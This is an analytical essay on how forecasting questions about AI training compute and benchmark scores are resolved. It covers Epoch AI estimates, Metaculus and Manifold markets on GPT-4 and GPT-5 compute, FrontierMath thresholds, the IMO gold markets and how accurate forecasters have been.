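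Cost estimates rest on further assumptions. Epoch spreads the purchase price of the chips over their useful life, assigns the run its share, adds the cost of energy and converts the total to 2023 dollars. It has cost estimates for only 225 models, compared with 1,429 for compute. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* reports that, by these estimates, the cost of the most expensive run rose about tenfold from GPT-4 to July 2026, to hundreds of millions of dollars.

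Whether a run passes $1 billion can depend on how its cost is defined. Manifold's *Will any frontier-class model training run be announced* resolves yes if a run costing more than $1 billion is disclosed or reliably reported by the end of 2026. The cost can be calculated from market prices for chip rental, which include the owner's profit, so a run could exceed $1 billion by this measure but not in Epoch's database. The market stood at 55% in May 2026, but it had only 100 mana in it, so that probability deserves no weight.

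### The 10²⁷ FLOP threshold

RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) has some of the most careful rules among questions of this kind. The question opened in September 2025 and asks whether a model trained with at least 10²⁷ FLOP, about 11.6 million petaFLOPS-days, will appear before 1 June 2027. Forecasters give separate probabilities for U.S. and non-U.S. developers.

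A developer's own statement takes precedence over any outside estimate. If the developer says nothing, the administrators wait for Epoch's figure, and if Epoch has stopped publishing estimates, they consult experts and other research organisations. The model must be published by 31 May 2027. Because the deadline applies to publication rather than the end of training, a run that finishes in April and leads to a release in July is too late. Once a model qualifies, the question resolves as of the publication date, and forecasts made after that date are not scored.

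Epoch's confidence grades don't affect how the question resolves. Suppose Epoch estimates a model at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and its errors are symmetric on a logarithmic scale. The chance that the true figure exceeds the 10²⁷ threshold is then about 15% if the estimate is graded "Confident", 31% if "Likely" and 37% if "Speculative", but the model would count as below the threshold in all three cases. An estimate of 1.1 × 10²⁷ would resolve the question as Yes despite being just as uncertain, and the rules don't cover later revisions by Epoch.

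Another rule voids the question if a model published before September 2025 turns out to have used 10²⁷ FLOP. This is fair to forecasters, who would otherwise have been predicting something that had already happened, but it means the question's outcome would not reflect an unexpectedly large run.

When the question opened, the largest known run was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 5.8 million petaFLOPS-days. It was still the largest on Epoch AI's list in September 2026. Yet Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated that November, reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold per year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. At that pace, somebody should have passed 10²⁷ FLOP around the end of 2025. The trend describes the five largest models at any time rather than the record alone, and a record can stand for a while without contradicting it. Still, a year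 with no known larger run means either that the largest runs are no longer growing as fast or that outsiders can no longer see them.

### A long shot and a missing bracket

In April 2025 a Manifold market gave a 9% chance that a model would use more than 10²⁸ FLOP in training before 2026. Passing that threshold required a 22-fold increase over Grok-3, the record holder at the time, in under nine months. At Epoch's growth rate for training compute, such an increase would take almost two years. The largest known run at the end of 2025 used about a twentieth of the threshold, so 9% seems too high even after allowing for secret runs.

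Manifold's *How much FLOP will be used to train the best language model* has a more basic defect, a gap between its answer brackets. It asked about the best model on 1 July 2025 whose weights (parameters) anyone could download. One bracket covers 3 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP and had 33% of the probability. The next starts at 3 × 10²⁶ and had 25%. No bracket covers 10²⁶ to 3 × 10²⁶, and the listed probabilities add up to about 99%, so the gap is not due to a hidden option.

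The gap lies between the two most popular answers, where a result was quite likely to fall. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for example, would have fit no bracket. Traders who noticed the gap could only guess which neighbouring bracket would be counted as correct, and the 25% on the higher bracket may include people who read it as "anything above 10²⁶". Even if the traders were skilled, their prices can't be turned into a clean forecast of open-model compute.

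## What happens when training compute is not disclosed

Metaculus has had two questions on the compute used to train GPT-4, and only one of them was answered. *How many FLOPS will be used to train GPT-4* (Tamay, 2022) asked for the total in FLOP. *If GPT-4 is announced before 2025, how many petaFLOPs will be used* (Barnett, 2022) asked for it in petaFLOP (10¹⁵ FLOP). OpenAI released the model in March 2023 but did not disclose the figure.

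| | Tamay's question | Barnett's question |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | January 2022 | November 2022 |
| Forecasters | 43 | 24 |
| Last pooled forecast | 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Result | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Ambiguous |
| Resolved | 23 October 2023 | 1 January 2025 |

The result of Tamay's question equals Epoch AI's estimate, which Epoch calculated from the hardware and the length of the training run and marked as low-precision. Metaculus' administrators apparently accepted an estimate in one case and not in the other. The most likely reason is the wording of the rules. If the developer doesn't disclose a figure, a question can resolve to a number only if its rules allow a credible estimate. Alternatively, the administrators may just have judged the same evidence differently fourteen months later.

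Tamay's question resolved at the equivalent of 21 billion petaFLOP, and forecasters on Barnett's question could have copied that answer. But more than a year later, in December 2024, Metaculus still showed a median of 3.95 billion for Barnett's question, with the middle half of the forecast between 2.0 and 9.1 billion. Most of these forecasts probably dated from before GPT-4's release. Anyone who expected the question to be voided had no reason to update, because voided questions don't affect scores.

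Compared with 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the last forecast on Tamay's question was too low by a factor of 1.6, and the last forecast on Barnett's question was too low by a factor of 5.4. The site's track record includes only the more accurate forecast, on Tamay's question.

Other forecasting questions also use GPT-4's estimated compute as a reference point. Metaculus' *When will a Chinese AI Lab train a model* (2023) set its threshold at 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, described as about 10% of GPT-4. It resolved on 28 May 2024, five weeks before the median date of its 14 forecasters. A revised estimate for GPT-4 would make that description wrong but would not change the threshold. A revision would matter more for another Metaculus question group, in which forecasters predict when a model will be trained with four, six or eight orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-4. If GPT-4 used three times as much compute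 as Epoch estimates, all of those thresholds would triple, and models would reach them about eight months later, assuming compute grows fivefold per year.

The start-up Inflection said its model Inflection-2.5 was trained with 40% of GPT-4's compute. Based on Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, that is 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch lists Inflection-2.5 at 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a question with a threshold of 10²⁵ could resolve either way.

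### A question that lost its referee

Metaculus' *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024) relied on a government's power to demand figures that the public never sees. The threshold was 10²⁶ FLOP, and the deadline was the end of 2025. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report models above that threshold to the government. The 32 forecasters gave a 90% chance of Yes.

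Metaculus annulled the question on 20 January 2025, the day President Trump took office and revoked Biden's order. The repeal is very probably the reason, since the dates match and Metaculus reserves annulment for questions that no longer match the facts, but this evidence is circumstantial.

The 90% forecast was about a legal process as much as about compute. xAI released Grok-3 the next month, trained with an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A model had therefore almost certainly passed the threshold with most of the year left, but the forecasters got no credit for predicting it.

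### GPT-5 used less than its predecessor

Under the original rules of Manifold's market on GPT-5's training compute, if OpenAI reports no figure, the market resolves using the first credible estimate in a linked database. Operations at any numerical precision count, and an estimate exactly on the boundary between two ranges goes to the higher one.

The original ranges overlapped. One ran from 5 × 10²⁵ to 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and another from 10²⁶ to 5 × 10²⁶, so a total of 2 × 10²⁶ would have fit both. After a trader asked about the overlap, the creator redrew the ranges in steps of roughly a factor of three. The trader who then sold their whole position thought that nobody had traded in the meantime, so the change probably did little harm, but in a busier market it would have altered existing bets.

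In June 2025 the three highest ranges, which start at 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, together had 60% of the probability. One trader started from Grok-3's total, assumed compute doubles every five months, and expected GPT-5 four to seven months after Grok-3, which gives around 10²⁷ FLOP.

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. A month later, Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concluded that GPT-5 had probably been trained with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Earlier whole-number generations of GPT had each used around 100 times as much training compute as the one before.

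Epoch's explanation starts from the balance between the two stages of training. Until about September 2024, most language models got 100 times as much pre-training as post-training. New methods for training models to reason then made extra post-training far more productive, to the point where a developer could cut pre-training roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch's illustration, $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training become $20 million and $2 million. (Epoch calls the size of the saving a rough estimate, and it varies by benchmark.)

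That explains why OpenAI could use less compute, but not why it didn't apply the new methods to GPT-4.5 to get an even better model. Epoch argues that post-training a model of that size takes many experiments and a lot of high-quality data, and that OpenAI was short of time. Anthropic's models were ahead at coding, and people had been expecting a GPT-5 since late 2023.

Epoch gave no FLOP figure for GPT-5, so we can't tell from its analysis which range is correct. But it expected GPT-4.5 to have used slightly less compute than Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If GPT-4.5 used 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP and GPT-5 used a quarter or a tenth of that, the 60% was on the wrong ranges. At a quarter, the correct range is one to which traders gave 10% in June. At a tenth, it is the lowest range, to which they gave 1.1%.

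I think the traders mistakenly applied a trend in the largest training runs to whichever model would be named GPT-5. Epoch believes GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt to build GPT-5. OpenAI did the large run, roughly on trend, and then gave the GPT-5 name to a smaller model.

Now that GPT-5 has been released, the market's clause about a missing release no longer matters, and the market resolves on the first credible estimate in the database. Using the first estimate could be a problem, because early estimates tend to rest on the least information and a better one published later would not change the resolution.

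Epoch treated GPT-5 as an exception and expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-6 has since come out, but outsiders can hardly check the prediction. Ritchie (2026) reports in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that almost none of the leading models of the past year has even a crude estimate of its training compute.

### What counts as training compute

Epoch's comparison covers only the final training run. If experiments count too, GPT-5 probably used more than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. A question that doesn't specify whether experiments count can therefore have two opposite answers that are both defensible.

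Reinforcement learning complicates the count even within the final run. The model generates attempts, which takes about two FLOP per parameter for each token, and then learns from them, which takes about six. If the developer uses every attempt, the total is about eight. If the developer discards three out of four, the model generates four tokens for each one it learns from, so the total per token learned from is about fourteen, eight for generation and six for learning. Applying the usual formula of six to only the tokens used for learning would then miss more than half the compute. This error hardly mattered when post-training was 1% of the total.

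Synthetic data, meaning text that one model generates to train another, raises a bigger problem. Epoch asks whether a small model's training compute should include the compute used to train the larger model that generated its data. Suppose a developer trains a large "teacher" with 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The teacher uses 10¹² parameters for each token and generates 10¹³ tokens, which takes another 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A smaller model then trains on this text with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The smaller model's total is 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP if only its own training counts, 6 × 10²⁵ if generating the data also counts, and 4.6 × 10²⁶ if the teacher's training counts as well. These totals would lead to three different answers in the GPT-5 market.

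| What counts | Total FLOP | Range in the GPT-5 market | Probability in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The small model's own training | 4 × 10²⁵ | Below 5 × 10²⁵ | 1.1% |
| Also writing the data | 6 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁵ to 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 10% |
| Also training the teacher | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 4.5 × 10²⁶ to 1.4 × 10²⁷ | 31% |

If a teacher model writes data for five small models and its compute is counted in full for each, the same compute is counted five times. Leaving it out makes a small model's performance look like the result of better methods, although the model couldn't exist without the teacher's large training run. For a question about scaling, it would be better to report the teacher's compute and the small model's compute separately.

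Manifold's *End of pre-training era for language models* shows how hard it is to compare even the compute used in different stages of training. The question resolves YES if some frontier model used more FLOP for fine-tuning than for pre-training before 2026. The creator counts all reinforcement learning as fine-tuning, as well as training on synthetic data that the developer adds after a first phase on ordinary text. Training on the same data would apparently count as pre-training if the developer mixed it in from the beginning.

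Epoch's numbers made a Yes quite possible. Epoch mentions an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. If post-training compute started at 1% of pre-training compute in September 2024, and pre-training compute stayed constant, the two would be equal after eight months. But that is an extrapolation, and resolving the market requires a developer's actual figures. On 9 January 2026 the creator reopened trading until the end of the year because nobody could tell whether the answer was Yes. The best candidate was Grok 4, though the commenter who proposed it called the evidence pretty weak. If the answer is still unclear at the end of 2026, the market resolves N/A.

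The price was 37% in March 2026, and it's easy to misread. Because an N/A cancels all trades, a fair price ignores that outcome:

price = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)).

A price of 37% could reflect a 10% chance of Yes, 17% of No and 73% of N/A, or a 37% chance of Yes and no chance of N/A. The price looks low to me because one developer's figures could establish a Yes, while a No requires figures for every frontier model. If the market resolves Yes or No, it should usually resolve Yes, unless traders expected the creator to treat missing figures as a No.

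### Anthropic's statement of December 2026

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute used to train the company's Claude models. IT之家 reported that most of those released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, some considerably less, and that some of the models below that level advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, reports that McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes post-training.

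One outsider promptly revised an estimate. Vladimir Nesov, replying to that post, had guessed that the Opus 4 models, part of the Claude family, started from a run of about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The guess assumed about 650 billion parameters in use for each token and 120 tokens of training data per parameter. Nesov now thinks 450 billion and 60 are more likely. The formula C = 6ND gives

6 × (6.5 × 10¹¹) × (7.8 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP

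for the old guess and

6 × (4.5 × 10¹¹) × (2.7 × 10¹³) ≈ 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

for the new one. Neither assumption changed by more than a factor of two, but the total fell by a factor of four.

As part of the revision, Nesov switched from assuming 8-bit numbers to assuming 16-bit ones, which older chips process about half as fast. The guessed number of chips therefore fell only by half, from the equivalent of 50,000 Nvidia H100s to 25,000. A market that counts operations "at any precision" counts 8-bit and 16-bit operations equally, although a 16-bit operation takes about twice the chip time.

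McCandlish's statement is of limited use for settling forecasting questions. Many questions give a developer's figure precedence over any estimate, but "most" doesn't specify which models. Questions about the largest training run are also the most likely to concern the exceptions. Nesov points out that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, having used more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

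McCandlish's statement does give a reason to distrust some market prices. Manifold's *How many FLOPs will go into training the first ASL-3 model?* concerns the first model to require the third level of safeguards under Anthropic's safety policy. The market's creator decided in November 2025 that this was Claude Opus 4.5. The market had 56% on the answers 3 × 10²⁶ and 10²⁷, and 6% on 10²⁶. McCandlish's statement doesn't directly cover Opus 4.5, which came out in 2025, but Nesov now thinks its training compute was probably below 10²⁶. If that is right, the market's estimate was too high, which is the direction of error McCandlish described. The market is weak evidence, though, because it had only six traders.

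Anthropic has reasons to publicise small runs. McCandlish believes that the company trains more efficiently than its competitors, and showing this would make it look good. But McCandlish used the figures to argue for stricter regulation. Anthropic had supported a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in California's law SB 53 as a starting point, and since June 2026 it has proposed 10²⁵ for large developers, which McCandlish expects to affect Anthropic more than most others. I take the figures as accurate but not as typical of the industry. Developers with large runs and ordinary results have less reason to disclose their compute, so disclosures are probably skewed in the same way as the questions that get an answer.

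McCandlish attributes much of the recent improvement to better algorithms. That would put 2026 closer to "better methods at constant compute" than to continued scaling, at least for Claude's final runs. But Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours if each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At an assumed $2 per hour, it costs about $140 million, or 1.4% of that quarter's spending. The rest goes to things like experiments and running the models for customers. So the answer to a question about final runs could be that scaling has stopped, even while the company's use of compute grows fourfold a year and some of that compute may well produce the better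 algorithms.

### Fallbacks, waiting and ranges

The most common remedy for an undisclosed figure is to name an outside estimator. This gets more questions answered, but a Yes then reflects an estimate rather than a disclosed figure. Even careful fallback rules can leave a case uncovered. The rules of the RAND Forecasting Initiative's question on 10²⁷ FLOP don't limit how long the administrators wait if Epoch is still publishing but can't estimate a particular model. This could realistically happen, because Ritchie finds that half of the models have no estimate and that these are mostly frontier models. A run above the threshold could then go uncounted, and the question would presumably resolve No.

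News reports are a weaker substitute. Manifold's *Will a machine learning training run exceed 10^25 FLOP in China* required credible media reporting of such a run before 2025. Journalists mostly depend on the same developers and estimators as everyone else, and a run that the media don't report doesn't count. The market's background text named GPT-3 as the largest run reported as of 2023, although Google's PaLM had used about eight times as much compute in 2022. If people disagree about which report is credible, the ASL-3 market falls back on a one-week poll of Manifold users. The poll will produce an answer, but the voters may know no more about the model than the traders did.

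Waiting for disclosure doesn't make a question's resolution less accurate, and sometimes the information does come out. In Manifold's *How many billion dollar AI training runs will occur in 2024?*, a trader noted that GPT-4 finished pre-training in 2022 but the public learned of it only in 2023, so a question that resolves on its deadline would miss runs like that. But the ASL-3 market, which will stay open until a credible FLOP figure appears, has a closing date in the year 9999. Until it resolves, traders' mana is tied up and nobody can score the forecast. A fixed limit on waiting, like the one year in the fine-tuning market, at least ensures that traders get their stakes back.

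Question writers could also account for the uncertainty of an estimate. For example, a question on 10²⁷ FLOP could resolve Yes only if Epoch's whole 90% interval lies above the threshold, No only if the whole interval lies below it, and otherwise be void. With Epoch's best grade, an error of a factor of three either way, Yes would require an estimate above 3 × 10²⁷ and No an estimate below about 3.3 × 10²⁶. Any estimate in the ninefold range between them would void the question. At fivefold growth per year, the largest runs would take about 16 months to cross that range. With the "Speculative" grade, the range is wider and crossing it would take more than four years, so the question would be useless for most of that time.

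Even when answer ranges are wide, an estimate can easily fall in the wrong one. If the top of a range is three times its bottom, about the spacing in the GPT-5 and ASL-3 markets, and a "Confident" estimate falls exactly in the middle, the true figure lies inside the range only about 59% of the time, assuming the errors are symmetric on a logarithmic scale.

### Calls for disclosure

Developers could end most of these disputes by publishing the numbers. Bachler (2026), in *AI leaders say they want transparency*, argues that developers should be required to do so. Ritchie, a co-author of that article, writes that developers already track training compute for regulatory reporting and could release it within a day. Ritchie's main reason for wanting disclosure is that it would help show whether progress comes mainly from compute or from better methods, which is close to the purpose of the forecasting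 questions. The time it takes to build chip factories, data centres and power grids would limit the speed of progress that depends mainly on compute, whereas progress from better methods could go much faster.

Disclosure has a competitive downside for developers. McCandlish admitted this was true for Anthropic, but thought the issue had become too important for continued secrecy. Kevin Lacker, a reader of Ritchie's article, objected that disclosed totals would be hard to compare, because companies would count FLOP in different ways and an operation on an old chip isn't worth the same as one on a new one. That is a good reason to publish the counting method and the number format alongside the total, but a poor reason to publish nothing, because differences in counting may amount to a factor of two or four, while Ritchie notes that current estimates can be off by a factor of 30.

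*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how they divide their compute between AI research, safety research and serving customers, with third-party auditors checking the reports, so that agreements to slow AI development can be verified. Anthropic has published a snapshot of its own allocation in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Such figures could settle questions about how much compute goes into research, and auditing would make them more trustworthy than a company's word. They wouldn't settle a question about the size of the largest training run, because a company can use the same research compute for one huge run or a thousand small ones.

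OpenAI and Anthropic have also begun to publish their pre-training loss, which doesn't depend on the later reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026) presents Anthropic's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and says that companies rarely share such data. Scaling laws describe loss, so these curves come much closer to testing scaling than benchmark scores do. But they plot loss against time and don't give the compute behind each point, so an outsider can't tell whether the loss fell because the runs grew or because the methods improved.

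## Questions on reaching a benchmark score by a date

A threshold question asks whether any model will reach a stated benchmark score by a stated date. Such questions can usually be resolved, because developers publish benchmark scores far more readily than training compute. But one model can have several scores on the same benchmark in the same month, depending on who ran the test and how, so the question's rules must specify which score counts.

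### The parts of a threshold question

FrontierMath, a set of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems, is the subject of many such questions. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and software checks the final answer. Models solved under 2% of the problems when the benchmark came out in 2024. Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* uses rules from a yearly forecasting survey by AI Digest, a project that tracks AI progress. The market divides the possible scores into ranges, so each boundary is a threshold. The table compares its rules with others that the question's writer could have chosen.

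| Part | Rule in the market | Another possible rule | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | "FrontierMath", no tiers named | Include Tier 4, a harder set added later | The average score falls |
| Score | A result on a boundary goes to the higher range | Only results above the boundary count | Exactly 40% drops one range |
| Date | Best performance as of 31 December | The report must appear by 31 December | A December result published in January is too late |
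| Tester | AI Digest decides what counts | Only Epoch AI's own runs count | OpenAI's 32% for its o3-mini model falls by more than half |
| Attempts | One final answer per problem | Any correct answer among many attempts counts | The best total for 2025 rises from 40.7% to at least 57% |
| Tools | Allowed if they give no unfair advantage over humans | No tools | The 32%, which o3-mini reached with the programming language Python, drops out |
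| Cost | No more compute than a human's wages for the task would buy | No limit | Very expensive runs count |
| Contamination | AI Digest adjusts or rejects scores that training on the problems has inflated | No such rule | A model that has seen the answers can win |

The number of attempts allowed can greatly affect the score. If a model solves a certain problem 5% of the time, the chance of at least one correct answer in 32 attempts is 1 − 0.95³², or about 81%. But repetition doesn't help with problems that a model never solves. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* describes 32 runs of GPT-5 at a medium setting. The share of problems solved at least once grew ever more slowly and seemed to level off below 50%. Counting every problem that any model had solved on any run brought the total to 57%.

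The cost rule would exclude some of these efforts. If a mathematician needs five hours for a problem and earns $100 an hour, the model may use up to $500 of compute on it. Another Manifold market on FrontierMath sets no maximum, so a run that exceeds this limit could still count there.

Traders argued longest about OpenAI's 32% score. One compared it to taking a school exam with unlimited time and ten tries, and thought companies had too much to gain from a high number. Another replied that OpenAI hadn't checked its model's attempts against the correct answers, and that the ability of the whole system, including its software and computing power, matters more than that of the model alone. The second trader's argument is reasonable for measuring what AI can do, but Epoch's standard set-up is better for testing scaling, because a developer's best score combines gains from training with gains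 from the computing used during the test.

### More than 85% on FrontierMath

The Metaculus question *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* had 293 forecasters and resolved No. In autumn 2025, Metaculus still showed a 14% chance of Yes.

The 14% forecast looks too high. Epoch estimated that all the models of the time, even with repeated runs, would together solve less than 70% of the problems. A Yes therefore required a model that could, within a few months, reliably solve many problems no model had ever solved. Forecasters had also cited possible errors in perhaps 10% of the problems as a reason for doubt. If 10% are flawed and always marked wrong, the maximum score is 90%, and passing 85% requires solving more than 94% of the sound problems. Old forecasts that had not been lowered may explain part of the 14%.

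The No resolution is very weak evidence about scaling, because a Yes was unlikely either way. If the chance of a Yes was 18% if scaling continued and 10% if it hit a wall, the No lowers the probability of continued scaling from 50% to about 48%.

Questions that asked for the best score distinguished better between good and bad forecasts. The best FrontierMath score by the end of 2025 was 40.7%. At one point the 15 forecasters on Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) had a median of 65.7%, which was 25 points too high, and the middle half of their forecasts ran from 52% to 78.5%. Traders on a copy of the Manifold market put a 59% probability on scores of 50% or more and only 12% on the range that contained the result.

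### The Olympiad market

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for secondary-school students, who get three problems and four and a half hours on each of two days. In February 2022 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold by 2025. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning about advanced AI, gave at least 16%. About 2,900 traders bet on the question in Manifold's market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, which would resolve Yes if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded.

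In the market's first days, one trader bet the price down from 58% to 40%. It stood at 69% in July 2024, after Google DeepMind's AlphaProof system reached a silver-medal score, and at about 85% in early 2025. It then fell to around 40% shortly before the result was announced. Some of the decline was reasonable, since time was running out and AlphaProof had needed days for some problems. Leading language models had also scored under 5% on the proofs of the American olympiad in spring 2025, although a newer Gemini model soon reached about 25%.

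Much of the discussion was about dates. Christiano's forecast was about an AI built before the contest, while Yudkowsky had written about the technical capability existing by the end of 2025. One trader on Manifold argued that OpenAI's o3 could settle the market early by solving the 2024 problems, if OpenAI confirmed that the model hadn't seen them. Christiano replied that only the 2025 contest now counted. Another trader expected every good model to know the 2025 solutions by December, and worried that a company would say it had filtered them out. The rules favoured Yes, because one acknowledgement was enough for the market to resolve that way.

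Christiano eventually wrote out detailed conditions. The AI could produce many candidate proofs but had to choose one for marking, and partial credit didn't count. The developer had to fix the software, the parameters and the computer cluster beforehand, and couldn't make a hundred full-length attempts and report the best. If a developer kept the running time secret and its system seemed to benefit from a very large computing budget, Christiano would assume it had exceeded the limit. A separate Manifold market, *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO)*, dealt with contamination more simply, by requiring a report within a month of the contest.

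In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems and earned 35 of 42 points, exactly the gold threshold. Three former medallists marked each proof, according to the announcement reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*. Google DeepMind reported the same score days later, and the contest's coordinators graded its proofs. Christiano confirmed the result, and the market resolved Yes.

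Other questions about the same contest ended differently.

| Question | Who or what had to qualify | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold, main market | Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledges a gold | Yes |
| Manifold, prize-currency copy | The same | N/A |
| Manifold, public models | A model that some outsiders could use before the contest | No |
| Polymarket | One of two named competitions shows that an AI has won | Last trades at 0.1 cents for Yes |

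Manifold had voided the prize-currency copy because its criteria weren't good enough for that kind of market, according to a comment on the site. Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) resolved No on 29 July, despite an objection from a trader who cited a paper in which researchers had drawn gold-level answers from the public model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The market's creator replied that the researchers had given the model hints and sampled one solution 20 times, and that people who know the solutions can always nudge a model towards them. The creator relied instead on an independent evaluation in which no public model came close to gold.

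The Polymarket contract, whose trades appear in Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, had a volume of about $1 million. It required a win in the IMO Grand Challenge or the Artificial Intelligence Math Olympiad, and for the Grand Challenge the system must be open-source before the contest. OpenAI's and Google's models didn't meet that condition. Polymarket used the same wording for the following year, and Struct's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026* shows Yes trading at 82 cents in mid-2026. Traders may have expected an open system to win this time, or some may have read only the contract's title.

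The gold medal was a crude threshold because it depended on how hard that year's problems were. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team. He rated the five solved problems 25 or below and the unsolved one 50. Only one other contest since 2000 had five problems that easy. Google had already announced in May that a model had solved a problem rated 30, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 the year before. If a typical hard problem had replaced one of the easy ones, the same models might have missed gold and the market might have resolved No. The models' reliability did impress Epoch, since they wrote five complete proofs with a single submission each.

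### Forecasts that were too low

Earlier forecasters made much larger errors than the Olympiad traders, nearly always by underestimating the scores. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts on the platform Hypermind of the best scores on four benchmarks in June of each year from 2022 to 2025. One was MATH, a set of competition problems with short answers, on which the best model then scored 6.9%.

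| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising deliberately distorted images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results on MATH and MMLU lay in the far upper tail of the forecasts. The forecasters had expected about 52% on MATH in June 2025, so roughly four years of predicted progress took one year. But they were too optimistic about progress on distorted images, which suggests they had misjudged language models in particular rather than AI in general. Alexander Wei, who later announced OpenAI's Olympiad result, recalled that he had also made a forecast for Steinhardt in 2021. He had predicted 30% on MATH by July 2025 and thought everyone else was too optimistic.

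Steinhardt repeated the exercise for June 2023. The Metaculus crowd did best this time, slightly ahead of Steinhardt's own forecasts. Hypermind's forecasters again set their medians for MATH and MMLU too low, even though they had seen the previous year's results.

Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament made the same kind of error in 2022 when they forecast scores on MATH, MMLU and the reading test QuALITY, and whether an AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025. In its follow-up, the Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters had given the four actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts 24.6%. For Olympiad gold alone, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%. Superforecasters had expected gold in 2035 and experts in 2030.

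The four outcomes are closely related, but the errors all go the same way, and forecasters kept revising their forecasts in one direction. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (2025) quotes successive median dates for Olympiad gold: 2043 as of July 2021, 2029 a year later, then 2028 and 2026. If forecasters had used all the available evidence, the revisions should have gone in both directions.

### The survey of 2025

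More recent forecasts err less consistently. For its survey on 2025, AI Digest collected forecasts from 421 people, mostly readers of its newsletter and followers on social media. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, so they were not a representative sample of forecasters. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the best scores at the end of 2025. OpenAI announced o3 around the time the survey opened, and the starting scores below include o3's results where they set a record.

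| Benchmark | Start | Median forecast | Result | Forecast minus result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | +7.1 points |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | −20 points |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | −12.6 points |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | −0.7 points |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | −0.03 |

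The median forecast missed by about 10 points on average across the four benchmarks scored in percentages, while a forecast of no change would have missed by about 30. The advantage was small on SWE-bench Verified, where the median missed by 7 points and a forecast of no change would have missed by 9, so nearly all of it comes from the other three benchmarks.

The forecasters' written reasons show that benchmark forecasts depend on more than the models' ability. On SWE-bench Verified, some expected fast progress because companies tune their models for that test and advertise the scores. On Cybench, many thought companies would hesitate to report high scores because these might suggest that their models could carry out cyberattacks. This expectation about publicity contributed to the largest error in the table. A few forecasters predicted RE-Bench scores above 1.82, the average of the estimated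 maximums on its seven tasks, so they had probably not looked at how the scale works.

The results were also somewhat uncertain. Epoch first reported a score of 66.3% on OSWorld and later revised it to 72.6%, enough to reverse the answer to a question with a 70% threshold. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven tasks.

People who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted higher scores than the rest, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Someone who thinks benchmarks are a poor measure of human-level AI can expect fast progress on them and still expect human-level AI to take decades. A good record of predicting scores therefore lends only limited support to a forecaster's wider views.

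On a few questions, early forecasters were more optimistic than later ones. Metaculus' *What will be the best score by an AI* (2025) concerned Humanity's Last Exam, a large set of expert-level questions from many fields. In March, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was 64.6%, with 14 forecasters. It later fell to 51.9%, with 54 forecasters, and was 49.5% late in the year. Most of the new forecasters may have been more cautious, but they had also seen several months of actual scores.

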